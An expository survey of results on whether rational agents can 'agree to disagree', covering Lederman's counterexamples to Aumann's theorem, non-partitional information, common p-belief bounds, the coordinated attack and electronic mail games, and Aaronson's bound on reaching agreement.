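One could object that Evens and Odds do not know that the other is fully rational. If there is only one rational prior, people who have common knowledge of their rationality also have common knowledge that they share a prior. Lederman's second example shows that even common knowledge of a shared prior is not enough.

There are seven states. Leo's cells are {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7}, and Ulrich's are {1,2} and {3,4,5,6,7}. They share one prior at states 1 to 4 and a different one at states 5 to 7. The weights below are proportional to the probabilities.

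| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the prior they share at 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight in the prior they share at 5–7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The event is {1,3,7}. Leo's posterior is 4/6 in both of his cells. Ulrich's is 1/2 at states 1 and 2, 4/8 at 3 and 4, and 5/10 at 5, 6 and 7. It is therefore common knowledge that Leo's posterior is 2/3, that Ulrich's is 1/2, that they share a prior and that they conditionalise it. They lack only common knowledge of which prior it is. At state 1 both know the prior, but Leo does not know that Ulrich knows it. Lederman notes that one can extend the example to include however many levels of knowledge one requires, and the disagreement remains.

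Lederman gives two ways in which fully rational people could fail to know which prior is the rational one. The rational prior may depend on physical chances, which nobody can know without evidence. Or it may be knowable by reflection alone, as mathematical truths are, but a rational person can still be uncertain of a hard mathematical truth. Lederman is not certain whether the rational prior gives a probability below 1/2 to the claim that spacetime is supersymmetric, and he thinks anyone who is certain either way is overconfident.

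The example does require someone who might not know his own prior. If Leo and Ulrich always had the same prior and each always knew his own, that prior would be the same throughout each of Leo's cells and each of Ulrich's. It would then be the same at every state reachable by moving from cell to cell, and Aumann's proof would apply. At state 3, Ulrich knows neither his prior nor all of his current probabilities, though he knows his probability for {1,3,7}.

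In a smaller example, this ignorance concerns only the prior. A coin lies under one of four cups, with a and b in the top row and c and d directly below them. Ann learns the row, Bob learns the column, and the event is that the coin is under a or d. Their shared prior depends on where the coin is.

| Coin under | Weight on a | Weight on b | Weight on c | Weight on d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
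| b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| d | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Ann's posterior is always 2/3 and Bob's is always 1/2. Each always knows all of their own current probabilities. If Ann learns that the coin is in the top row, her two possible priors differ only in their weight on c, which she has ruled out. The only thing she doesn't know about herself is what she would have thought with different evidence. This fits a reading of priors that Lederman mentions, in which a prior describes how someone is disposed to respond to evidence and need not be an opinion they ever held.

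A defender of Aumann can point out that the theorem rules out any single prior producing these posteriors. The defender will therefore ask for a prior over priors, a shared initial opinion about which prior is right, though whether people have one is a separate question.

### Arnheim and Diotima

Doubt about how someone updates has the same effect. Arnheim and Diotima have common knowledge that they share a uniform prior over six states. Arnheim learns {1,2,3} or {4,5,6} and always conditionalises. Diotima learns {1,2} or {3,4,5,6}. She conditionalises on {1,2}, but if she learns {3,4,5,6} she gives probability 1/2 to state 6 and 1/6 to each of 3, 4 and 5.

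The event is {1,6}. At every state, Arnheim's posterior for this event is 1/3 and Diotima's is 1/2. At state 1 both have conditionalised correctly, but Arnheim cannot rule out state 3, where Diotima would have arrived at 1/2 by mistake. If he had known that she always conditionalises, he would not have known her posterior, because it would have been 1/2 at states 1 and 2 and 1/4 at state 3.

Lederman draws a weaker conclusion from this case than from that of Leo and Ulrich. On the views he considers, common knowledge of rationality includes common knowledge that everyone conditionalises, so the example shows only that the theorem needs such knowledge.

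### Clarisse and Walter

In the example about positive introspection, Clarisse looks at a distant rectangle and cannot detect differences of less than 0.6 cm in height or width. Lederman applies the philosopher Timothy Williamson's principle that knowledge requires a margin for error. If the rectangle is 10 cm tall, Clarisse does not know that it is not 10.5 cm tall, because she cannot tell those heights apart.

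The experimenters roll a fair eight-sided die. Six sides select a rectangle, and each of these leaves Clarisse with the following possibilities.

| Actual rectangle (cm) | Rectangles Clarisse cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 10 × 10, 10.5 × 10.5 |
| 10 × 11 | 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5 |
| 10.5 × 10.5 | 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5 |
| 11 × 10.5 | 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10, 11.5 × 11 |
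| 11.5 × 10 | 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10 |
| 11.5 × 11 | 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 11 |

If the die lands on one of its last two sides, the experimenters show Clarisse either the 10 × 10 or the 10.5 × 10.5 rectangle, with a large card saying that it is one of these two. She still doesn't know which one it is. Walter knows how the experiment works, including what Clarisse would learn in each case, but he learns nothing about the roll.

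The event is that the roll selected an extreme rectangle, meaning 10 × 10 (with or without the card), 10 × 11, 11.5 × 10 or 11.5 × 11. Five of the eight sides select one, so Walter's posterior is 5/8. Clarisse's is always 1/2, because half of the possibilities she has left are extreme. Both posteriors are common knowledge.

If the rectangle is 10 × 10 and there is no card, Clarisse knows that it is not 11 × 10.5. But for all she knows, it is 10.5 × 10.5, and in that case she could not rule out 11 × 10.5. So she knows that the rectangle is not 11 × 10.5 without knowing that she knows it. Also, each extreme rectangle appears in two of the sets in the table and each of the two middle ones in four, so a sum over all the sets counts each middle rectangle twice as often as each extreme one.

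When there is a card, Clarisse has full positive introspection. If one of the card sides comes up, all the weak conditions hold at the actual state. Walter's doubt about what kind of knowledge she has is enough to produce the disagreement. Lederman suggests that the other six cases need not be real outcomes. They could represent Walter's uncertainty about whether human knowledge has positive introspection, which he might regard as a question for psychologists.

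Someone who applies margins for error to knowledge itself may conclude that nobody has common knowledge of anything substantial. The theorem would still be true but would rarely apply. Lederman's example requires a more moderate view, where positive introspection sometimes fails but people can still have common knowledge of posteriors.

### Models without partitions

Economists had studied such failures long before Lederman, who credits Cave, Bacharach, Geanakoplos, Samet, and Rubinstein and Wolinsky with work that implied countermodels of this kind. His own addition is that all the weak conditions can hold at the actual state.

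*Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021), written in 1989, lets the set of states a person cannot rule out vary freely from state to state. This covers people who forget, ignore bad news or do not notice when nothing happens. Geanakoplos finds that two conditions are necessary and sufficient to prevent common knowledge of different posteriors: each person must never rule out the true state, and her information must be balanced.

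Information is balanced if, within any self-evident event, one can assign weights, possibly negative, to the sets an agent might learn so that the weights of the sets containing any given state add up to 1. In a partition, every cell has weight 1. For the person who never notices that her smoke alarm is silent, {ringing} has weight 0 and {ringing, silent} has weight 1. Aumann's proof still works with balanced information, because multiplying the equation for each set by its weight and adding the results counts every state exactly once.

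Clarisse's information is not balanced. Let x be the weight of the set of four rectangles she is left with at 10.5 × 10.5, and y the weight of the other set of four. The weights of the sets containing any given rectangle must add up to 1. Each extreme rectangle is in one set of four and one set of two, so the sets of two must have weight 1 − x if they contain the 10.5 × 10.5 rectangle, and 1 − y if they contain the 11 × 10.5 one. Adding the weights at 10.5 × 10.5 then gives 2(1 − x) + x + y = 1, so x = y + 1. The same sum for 11 × 10.5 gives y = x + 1, and no numbers satisfy both equations.

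Geanakoplos also shows that betting is harder to prevent than disagreement about probabilities. A gambler wins a dollar at state b and loses one at a or c. His prior gives b a probability of 3/7 and a and c 2/7 each. At a he learns only that the state is a or b, at b he learns that it is b, and at c he learns only that it is b or c, so he never learns that he will lose. He always bets, because he expects to gain 20 cents at a and c and is certain of gaining a dollar at b. A person who learns nothing will always take the other side, since he expects to gain 1/7 of a dollar.

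It is common knowledge that they both bet. But the gambler has positive introspection and balanced information, so he and the other person cannot have common knowledge of different posteriors. His probability for b is 3/5 in two states and 1 in the third, but he is willing to bet in all three. Geanakoplos proves that such bets cannot be an equilibrium if, in addition, the sets a person might learn overlap only when one contains the other.

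Geanakoplos also offers Aumann's defenders a reply. Anyone with such information makes the same decisions as someone with a partition and a different prior. When Clarisse sees no card, each of the six sets she might be left with comes from only one rectangle, but she treats every rectangle in the set as possible. A defender can say that she has a mistaken prior about which rectangles lead to which sets, and that Walter doesn't make this mistake, so the two don't share a prior. Geanakoplos accepts both descriptions but prefers his own because it explains where the mistaken prior comes from.

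This reply is weaker if Williamson is right. If Clarisse could tell which of the six sets she was left with, she could work out the exact rectangle from what she knows about the experiment. On Williamson's view she cannot tell, because she does not fully know what her own evidence is. She has made no mistake in reasoning, and a better prior would not help her see more clearly.

### Yes and Maybe

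The remaining examples concern false beliefs, so they replace common knowledge with common belief, which can be false. Suppose there are two equally likely states, α and β, and two people called Yes and No. Whichever state is true, Yes is certain that it is β and No is certain that it is α, so one of them must be wrong. They began with the same prior, yet they commonly believe that they are certain of opposite things.

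In Lederman's second version, the actual state is β and neither person has a false belief. Yes is again certain of β at both states, and so gives α probability 0. The other person, Maybe, learns nothing and gives each state probability 1/2. These probabilities are common belief between them. Both have conditionalised the same prior, and they disagree only because Maybe thinks that Yes might be mistaken. Lederman compares them to a dogmatist and a sceptic.

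This is probably the most familiar of his cases, since we often think someone else may have made a mistake. It is also awkward for Bayesians who follow Leonard Savage. Someone who conditionalises becomes certain of her evidence, and in Savage's framework she may be certain of something false without being irrational. Common knowledge that everyone is rational would then not rule out that someone has updated on a falsehood.

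### Collins on blindspots

The philosopher John Collins had already described disagreements of this kind in *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, and Lederman credits him along with Bonanno and Nehring. Collins calls a state a blindspot for someone if she would rule it out were it true, so α is a blindspot for Yes. You cannot coherently believe that you are wrong about the rain, though I can coherently believe it about you.

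Collins proves a version of the theorem for common belief. If two people have the same prior and each gives her own blindspots prior probability zero, they cannot have common belief in different posteriors. Without the second condition they can, as in his example of two people with a uniform prior over u, v and w. One learns nothing and the other always rules out w, so their posteriors for w are 1/3 and 0.

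People who accept Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle have a reason to accept the condition. Roughly, the principle says that someone who is certain she will later assign a particular probability to a claim should assign it that probability now. Someone who gives her own blindspot a positive prior thinks she may later become certain of something false, which Collins says violates the principle.

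He concludes from his theorem that two people who have beliefs about each other's beliefs cannot coherently have the same prior. I should give my own blindspots probability zero, but I have no reason to do this for yours, because you may well be wrong. On his view, the agreement theorem is therefore correct but vacuous.

Collins and Lederman both think that rational people can agree to disagree, but they disagree about whether such people share a prior. On Collins's view, Yes should have given α probability zero from the start, so she and Maybe never shared a rational prior. Lederman replies that Reflection has clear counterexamples unless it is restricted to people who are certain that their future evidence will be true. For example, someone who knows that a drug will convince her that she can fly should not believe now that she can fly. Yes and Maybe both initially thought that Yes might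 update on a falsehood, so the restricted principle does not apply to them.

Collins raises another difficulty, which this reply does not remove. Yes is in the same condition at α and β, so she cannot tell them apart by what she learns. It is hard to see how the content of her evidence could be {β} when she would have had the same evidence at α. If the content is {α, β}, she has learned nothing, and conditionalising would leave her at 1/2, the same as Maybe. Lederman allows that people who think evidence must be true will not count someone who updates on a falsehood as fully rational. He suggests that they may still call her reasonable and say that people can reasonably agree to disagree.

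Evidence might be immune to error if it concerned only how things look. Even if I am wrong that an object is yellow, it may seem certain that it looks yellow to me. Collins answers that people also want beliefs about the object itself, and that philosophers who tried to derive these by secure steps from beliefs about how it looks did not succeed.

### How finely balanced the examples are

Lederman admits that his finite examples of doubt about priors and updating feel artificial. The case of Evens and Odds depends on exact numbers. If Odds's second prior gave state 5 a probability of 3/8 and each of the others 1/8, his posterior after learning {4,5,6} would be 2/5. His announcement of "1/3" at state 1 would then publicly rule out states 4, 5 and 6. Evens would repeat "1/2", which would rule out state 3, because she would have said "0" there. Odds would be left with {1,2} and would also move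 to 1/2. With the original numbers, his announcement reveals no information, so the exchange of information never begins.

This does not rescue the theorem as Aumann stated it, because a single counterexample shows that the stated assumptions do not imply the conclusion. But it weakens examples like this one as explanations of why scientists and jurors disagree, since their doubts are unlikely to balance so precisely. Lederman suggests that realistic doubts usually range over an interval, as when a physicist knows only that her probability for the big bang is between 0.9 and 1, but he leaves such cases aside because they need more technical machinery. Yes and Maybe need no such balance, since they disagree under any prior that gives both states some probability.

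### Agreement about decisions

Attempts to keep agreement despite false beliefs have had mixed success. Tarbush (2011), in *Generalisation of Samet's (2010) agreement theorem*, extends Samet's theorem about detectives to people who may act on false information, but the extension still needs Samet's less informed third person. Tarbush worries about a case with the same structure as Yes and No, where one person always believes a claim and the other always believes its negation. Adding the third person forces the first two to act alike. On one reading, this just means that their actions cannot depend on the claim, which makes their agreement trivial.

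Lederman also questions the sure-thing principle. Suppose Savage's businessman can bet on the election with a bookmaker who charges a small fee and whose odds match the businessman's probabilities. He would bet if he knew that the Republican would win, and he would also bet if he knew that the Democrat would win. But he doesn't know who will win, so he should not bet, because he expects to gain nothing and would have to pay the fee. Someone could object that betting on the Republican and betting on the Democrat are different actions, and Lederman grants that it is controversial whether the example affects the formal principle.

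### Closing the gap between information and certainty

Yang and Brandenburger respond to such failures by rebuilding the theorem from weaker assumptions. In their four-state example, Ann learns {b,c} and is certain of b, while Bob learns {a,b,c} and is certain of c. The example has partitions and a common prior, which shows that these are not enough to guarantee agreement. They attribute the disagreement to the difference between what people are informed of and what they are certain of.

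Their own theorem uses neither a common prior nor partitions. It starts from a conditional probability space, which is a family of possible pieces of information, which may overlap, together with the probabilities a person would have after receiving each one. These probabilities follow a chain rule. If E lies inside F and F inside G, the probability of E given G is the probability of F given G times the probability of E given F. Ann and Bob cannot have common certainty of different probabilities if three further conditions hold.

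- Certainty reflection: whoever gives an event probability q is certain that she does.
- 1-closedness: if a person would be certain of an event after receiving some piece of information, the part of that information in which the event holds is itself a possible piece of information for her.
- Local consistency: Ann and Bob have the same probabilities given the smallest piece of information that contains the true state and belongs to both their families.

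Yang and Brandenburger show that adding the missing events always produces 1-closedness. In their example, Bob is certain of {b,c} when he receives {a,b,c}, and his prior makes him certain of {b,d}. Both sets therefore become possible pieces of information for him, and so does their overlap, {b}. At the true state b, his information is now {b}, so he is certain of b and agrees with Ann.

This removes the disagreement, but it also changes Bob's probability for b from 0 to 1 although nothing new has happened to him. The new model probably no longer describes the same person. A conflict also remains, because if both received {b,c}, Ann would be certain of b and Bob of c. Yang and Brandenburger conclude that the requirement of equal probabilities must apply after the events are added, not before.

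Their framework also describes Yes and Maybe differently from Lederman's. It requires {α, β} to be a possible piece of information for both people. Given this information, Yes is certain of β and Maybe is not, so the two violate local consistency. Their disagreement then comes from a difference between the two people themselves, as it does on Collins's view.

Of the three conditions, only local consistency concerns the actual state alone. Certainty reflection must hold at every state, and each person's conditional probabilities do not change between states. The model therefore cannot represent Leo's doubt about Ulrich's prior, which would require conditional probabilities that vary from state to state.

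## The view that slight uncertainty allows only slight disagreement

Lederman keeps the posteriors commonly known and weakens what people know about priors, updating and evidence. Other theorists keep the common prior and the partitions but weaken the common knowledge of posteriors. Suppose Ann tells Bob her opinion over a bad phone line. Both may be 99% sure that he heard her correctly, 99% sure that the other is 99% sure, and so on, although neither is ever certain. Aumann's theorem does not apply to them, but Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proved that a doubt of 1% still limits how far apart their opinions can be. Aumann's theorem would have little practical value without such a limit.

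### Common p-belief

Ann p-believes an event if her posterior for it is at least p. An event is common p-belief if Ann and Bob both p-believe it, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on. As with common knowledge, we can avoid checking this endless list. An event is evident p-belief if both people p-believe it whenever it happens. An event C is common p-belief at a state if the state belongs to some evident p-belief event E and both people p-believe C throughout E. If p is 1 and every state has positive probability, common p-belief is the same as common knowledge.

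Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, gives an example with three states. For p = 0.9, it works like drawing a ticket at random from one red, nine white and one blue. Ann learns only whether the ticket is blue, and Bob learns only whether it is red. Each assesses the probability that the ticket is not blue.

Suppose the ticket is white. Ann's posterior is 1. Bob has ruled out only the red ticket, so his is 9/10. Neither knows the other's posterior. Ann can't rule out red, which would make Bob's posterior 1, and Bob can't rule out blue, which would make Ann's 0. But whenever the ticket is white, each considers ten tickets possible, nine of them white. "White" is therefore evident 0.9-belief, and it is common 0.9-belief that their posteriors are 1 and 0.9.

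In Aumann's example with the states a, b, c and d, Ann and Bob know each other's posteriors of 1/2 and 1/3 at state a. The event {a,b} is evident 2/3-belief because, when it occurs, Ann is certain of it and Bob, who has learned {a,b,c}, gives it probability 2/3. Their posteriors are therefore common 2/3-belief at a, but not common p-belief for any larger p.

### Why the posteriors must be close

Monderer and Samet proved that if two posteriors are common p-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman reduced this bound to 1 − p and gave an example showing that no smaller bound holds in general. His proof follows Aumann's but allows for error. Let C be the event that Ann's posterior for X is r and Bob's is s. Suppose C is common p-belief, with p above zero, and let E be the evident event from the definition.

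1. Let A be the set of states at which Ann p-believes E, and B the set at which Bob does. A consists of whole cells of Ann's partition, because her probabilities are the same throughout a cell, and B consists of whole cells of Bob's. E lies inside both A and B because it is evident p-belief.
2. In each of Ann's cells in A, at least a share p of the probability belongs to E, and so to B. Adding up the cells gives P(B | A) ≥ p. In the same way, P(A | B) ≥ p.
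3. Each of Ann's cells in A contains a state in E. At that state she p-believes C, so the cell also contains a state where her posterior is r. It must then be r throughout the cell, which gives P(X | A) = r. In the same way, P(X | B) = s.
4. Let x be the probability of X given the overlap of A and B. Ann's posterior r is an average of x, with a weight of at least p, and the probability of X in the rest of A, which could be anything from 0 to 1. So r lies between px and px + (1 − p).
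5. Bob's posterior s lies in the same interval for the same reason. The interval has width 1 − p, so r and s differ by at most 1 − p.

In the lottery, the overlap of A and B contains only the white tickets, so x is 1 and the interval runs from 0.9 to 1, with Ann and Bob at its two ends.

Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, derives the larger bound by measuring how far each posterior can be from x. Each can be up to 1 − p away, so two posteriors on opposite sides of x would differ by at most 2(1 − p). But Ann's posterior can be 1 − p above x only if x is 0, and then Bob's cannot be below x.

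For p = 0.9, Neeman's bound on the gap between posteriors is 0.1 and Monderer and Samet's is 0.2. For p = 0.5, the bounds are 0.5 and 1, so only Neeman's limits the gap. A lottery with one ticket of each colour reaches his bound, since the posteriors are 1 and 1/2. In Aumann's example p is 2/3, so Neeman's bound allows a gap of 1/3, but the actual gap is 1/6.

A gap of 0.1 can still matter a great deal. In the lottery with eleven tickets, Ann is certain that the ticket is not blue, while Bob gives blue a probability of 1/10. If blue stood for a fatal reaction to a drug, two doctors with these opinions might well make different decisions. The theorem limits the difference between two probabilities, but the larger can be many times the smaller.

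### Weaker conditions and other measures

Common p-belief is a stronger assumption than the proof needs. Step 2 establishes its inequality for each cell, but steps 4 and 5 use only the averages P(B | A) and P(A | B). Geanakoplos noticed in 1994 that Monderer and Samet's argument works under a weaker condition, which Morris calls weak common p-belief. An event C satisfies this condition if there are two sets, A made up of Ann's cells and B made up of Bob's, such that both contain the true state, each has probability at least p given the other, and C has probability at least p given either. Weak common p-belief is the common p-belief that Ann and Bob could have if they ignored some of their information.

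Morris also proves a partial converse. If an event of a suitable form is not weak common p-belief at any state, there is a quantity between 0 and 1 for which Ann's and Bob's expectations differ by (1 − p)/2 whenever the event happens. A similar bound applies to trade in an asset worth between 0 and 1. If it is weak common p-belief that Ann values the asset at q or more and Bob values it at q′ or less, then q exceeds q′ by at most 2(1 − p).

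In *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, Christina Pawlowitsch, Stefan Schrott and Daniel Toneian use two error rates, δ and ε, to measure how close an event is to being common knowledge. An event C is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event B if two conditions hold.

- Both people can almost tell whether B has happened. For each of them, some union of their cells differs from B only on states whose total probability is at most δ × P(B).
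- B almost implies C. The part of B outside C has probability at most ε × P(B).

When δ and ε are both zero, (δ, ε)-common knowledge is ordinary common knowledge. By the main theorem for events, if two posteriors are (δ, ε)-common knowledge and 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, they differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ).

In the lottery, let B be the event that the ticket is white. The union of cells closest to B is "not blue" for Ann and "not red" for Bob, and each contains the nine white tickets and one other. So δ is 1/9, ε is 0, and the bound is 0.2. If B is instead the whole set of tickets, δ is 0, ε is 2/11, and the bound is about 0.18. Neeman's bound of 0.1 is tighter than both.

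The new theorem covers more cases than the earlier ones because it applies to ranges as well as exact values. When evidence varies continuously, as a temperature does, the probability that Ann's posterior has one exact value is usually zero, so the earlier theorems rarely apply. Under the new theorem, if it is (δ, ε)-common knowledge that Ann's posterior lies in one interval and Bob's in another, then some point in Ann's interval differs from some point in Bob's by no more than the same bound.

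The three also study conversations over a noisy channel. Ann and Bob repeatedly tell each other their current estimates of a quantity, and random noise with variance at most v distorts each number. In the limit, the expected square of the difference between their estimates is at most 2√(v × V), where V is the variance of the quantity. For an event with a prior probability of 1/2, V is 1/4, so noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point allows a root-mean-square gap of up to ten points. The bound is loose, but it holds for any noise distribution with variance at most v.

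Eric Pacuit and Leo Yang ask how much of probability theory such bounds require. In *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, they replace probabilities with values on any scale with a top and a bottom, even if some values cannot be compared. They find that Neeman's theorem then amounts to a condition on pairs of sets. If A and B each have plausibility at least d given the other, an event's plausibility given A can exceed its plausibility given B by at most the distance from d to the top of the scale. Steps 4 and 5 of Neeman's proof establish this condition.

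Pacuit and Yang's first version of the theorem needs counterparts of addition and multiplication. The second version replaces multiplication with two conditions on how plausibilities compare. Both versions also need a relative of the sure-thing principle: if an event's plausibility lies between two values given each of several non-overlapping sets, it also lies between those values given the union of the sets. The results cover people whose beliefs are not ordinary probabilities, but everyone must start from the same plausibility measure.

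### Coordinated attack

People who have to act together can fail to do so even when they are nearly certain of the relevant facts. In the coordinated attack problem, which Gray introduced in 1978, two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

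The first general sends the message "attack at dawn". Even if it arrives, he won't know, so he doesn't dare attack. The second general sends a confirmation, but he doesn't know whether it will arrive, and he expects the first general not to attack without it. If the first general confirms the confirmation, he is again waiting for a reply.

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990) that the generals can attack only if they have common knowledge that they are attacking. Suppose they follow a plan under which neither ever attacks alone. A general can act only on what he has learned, so if he attacks, he also attacks in every state he cannot rule out. Under the plan, the other general attacks in those states too. Whenever they attack, each therefore knows that both are attacking, which makes the joint attack self-evident and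 so common knowledge.

Halpern and Moses also proved that messengers cannot provide this common knowledge. As *Common knowledge revisited* explains, when delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been so without them. Generals who start without a plan to attack will therefore never attack.

This result depends on requiring that neither general ever attack alone. Suppose each messenger gets through 99% of the time, and the generals accept a small risk that one of them attacks alone. The first sends one messenger and attacks regardless, and the second attacks if the messenger arrives. When they attack together, the second is certain that both are attacking, and the first assigns this a probability of 0.99. The joint attack is therefore evident 0.99-belief after a single message.

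### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes a related problem that remains even if the players accept small risks. The version here has simpler payoffs and uses the probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. The situation is ordinary with probability 0.51 and special with probability 0.49, and only Ann learns which it is.

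If the situation is special, Ann's computer sends a message to Bob's. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Ann and Bob each see how many messages their own computer has sent, and then choose whether to act or wait. Someone who waits gets 0. Someone who acts gets 1 if the situation is special and the other person also acts, and otherwise loses 2. Acting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 2/3.

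1. If Ann's computer has sent nothing, the situation is ordinary, so she waits.
2. If Bob's computer has sent nothing, either the situation is ordinary (probability 0.51) or Ann's first message got lost (0.49 × 0.01). He is about 99% sure that it is ordinary, so he waits.
3. If Ann's computer has sent one message, she knows that the situation is special. Either her message got lost (0.01) or it arrived and Bob's confirmation got lost (0.99 × 0.01). The first is slightly more likely, at about 0.5025, and in that case Bob waits, by step 2. The chance that he acts is at most 0.4975, so she waits.
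4. If Bob's computer has sent one message, he also knows that the situation is special. It is again slightly more likely that his own message got lost than that Ann's reply did. If his got lost, Ann waits, by step 3, so he waits too.

The same reasoning applies to every higher count. Oyama's (2015) lecture slides, titled *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* after Monderer and Samet's paper, give the general formula. If each message is lost with probability ε, the chance that the player's own last message was lost is 1/(2 − ε), which is always above one half. Ann and Bob therefore wait even after their computers exchange a thousand messages. Each step relies on the previous one, so the argument also requires each player to trust the other's reasoning through as many steps as there were messages.

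If the computers sent only the first message, with no confirmations, Ann would be 99% sure that it had arrived. If it had, Bob would be certain of that, and both could act on it. When the computers also send automatic confirmations, Ann thinks her message probably got lost if she doesn't receive one. Morris points out that better information can reduce the degree of common p-belief in this way, and so make coordination harder.

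*Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result also holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and for larger groups who meet publicly but never all at once. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, which makes coordination possible again. If messages rarely get lost, a player who hears from the mediator can be nearly sure that the other has heard as well.

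### Many levels of knowledge and high probability at every level

Each message that arrives in the electronic mail game adds a level of knowledge. After a thousand deliveries, both players know that the situation is special, both know that both know it, and so on for a thousand levels. At the next level, one of them assigns a probability below one half to the event that level requires. So however long the exchange lasts, it is not common p-belief that the situation is special, for any p of 1/2 or more.

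In the lottery, by contrast, Ann and Bob do not know each other's posteriors when the ticket is white, so they lack even the first level of mutual knowledge. But they assign a probability of at least 0.9 at every level. Common 0.9-belief therefore does not require certainty at any level, and even a thousand levels of certainty do not guarantee it. Coordination depends on the probabilities at all levels, because a doubt at level 1,001 gives one player a reason to wait, which gives the other a reason to wait at level 1,000, and so on down.

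High probability at every level can mean two things. Common p-belief requires that both agents p-believe the event, both p-believe that both p-believe it, and so on. Iterated p-belief requires only that Ann p-believes the event, p-believes that Bob p-believes it, and so on, and likewise for Bob. Iterated p-belief is weaker because someone can give each of two claims a probability of 0.999 but give a lower probability to both being true. Morris constructs a model in which an event is very likely to be iterated 0.999-belief but is never common 0.501-belief. The model needs about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ states, so the difference may rarely matter at such extremes. With Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian's notion, both kinds of list lead to the same definition.

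### Agreement where coordination fails

Rubinstein's game is consistent with the view that slight uncertainty allows only slight disagreement about probabilities. Suppose at least one message has arrived, and Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that the message that finally got lost was Ann's. Ann's estimate is 0.5025 and Bob's is 0.4975, because each thinks the lost message is slightly more likely to be their own. These posteriors are common p-belief only for p up to 0.4975, so Neeman's bound would allow them to differ by about 0.5, but they differ by only 0.005.

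Weak common p-belief explains why the disagreement is so small. Let A be the event that the situation is special, and B the event that the first message arrived. Ann's posterior is the same throughout A, and Bob's is the same throughout B. B has probability 0.99 given A, and A is certain given B. Steps 4 and 5 of Neeman's proof then show that the posteriors can differ by at most 0.01. Morris concludes that approximate agreement requires only weak common p-belief, while coordination requires common p-belief, so two people may hold almost the same opinion and still be unable to coordinate.

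### Which kinds of opacity the bounds cover

The bounds allow complete uncertainty about the other person's evidence, as Aumann's theorem does, and also some uncertainty about his posterior. They cover uncertainty about his information structure only if the model includes it as additional states with a common prior. Adding these states can prevent the posteriors from being common knowledge, but the bounds can still apply. In Liang's example with the states 1c, 1t, 2c and 2t, Ann is unsure whether Bob has seen the number, and their posteriors are not common knowledge at any state. If Bob sees the number with probability 0.99, their posteriors at 1c are common 0.99-belief.

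But small doubts can add up. If the posteriors depend on ten independent facts about the other person's information, and Ann is 99% sure of each, she is only about 90% sure of all ten.

The bounds do not help people who are certain of something false about each other's information, like the pair who each assumed that the other had tossed the coin only once. The bounds also require each person to be certain of her own probabilities, because Step 1 depends on it. Someone like Clarisse, who does not fully know what her own evidence is, may lack this certainty.

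The bounds also do not cover doubt about the prior itself. In step 4, x is the same number for Ann and Bob only because both derive it from the same P. In Lederman's example, Leo and Ulrich have common knowledge of their posteriors, so p is 1 and the bound would be 0, but their posteriors differ by 1/6.

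## The view that a tested record can replace knowledge of other minds

The bounds on disagreement still require Ann and Bob to share a prior and to understand each other's information structure. A group of computer scientists has tried to drop both requirements. In their protocols, people compare announcements with what later happened and use this record in place of knowledge about the other person's mind. The work builds on earlier results about conversations between people who do share a prior.

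### Why conversations end in agreement

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that exchanges like the one over the states a, b, c and d end in agreement. The theorem has a short proof when there are finitely many states.

When Ann announces her posterior, Bob rules out every state at which she would have announced a different one. This can split cells of his partition, and his announcements can split cells of hers in the same way. Finitely many states allow only finitely many splits, so eventually the announcements stop splitting cells. Ann's posterior is then the same throughout each of Bob's cells as well as each of her own, so it is the same throughout the cell of the meet and is therefore common knowledge. Bob's posterior is common knowledge for the same reason, so by Aumann's theorem the two are equal.

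This leaves open how long the conversation takes. Liang's limit is the total number of cells in the two partitions, which can be enormous. If Ann and Bob each know the answers to 40 different yes-or-no questions, each partition has about a trillion cells.

### A limit that does not depend on how much people know

In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Scott Aaronson rejected the conjecture he began with, that honest, rational people disagree because reaching agreement would take too long. Suppose Ann and Bob are estimating a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an event. They want their estimates to be within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ according to their shared prior. If they take turns announcing their estimates, they need at most 1/(δε²) announcements, however many possible states of the world there are. To agree within 1/4 with a probability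 of 3/4, for example, they need at most 64 announcements.

The proof uses an observation by the economist Robin Hanson. Once Ann has told Bob her estimate, she should expect his next estimate to equal hers on average. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Ann thinks there is a 90% chance. After she tells him so, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, rather than expecting a small move to 10% or 15%. He may move to 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows.

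1. Let A be the estimate that Ann announces, and B Bob's estimate after hearing it. Among the states at which Ann announces a particular number, the average of B is that number.
2. It follows that the average of B² over all states equals the average of A² plus the average of (B − A)².
3. If they are still more than ε apart with a probability of at least δ, the average of (B − A)² is greater than δε².
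4. The same holds when Bob speaks and Ann listens. Until they agree, each announcement therefore raises the average squared estimate by more than δε². This average cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such announcements.

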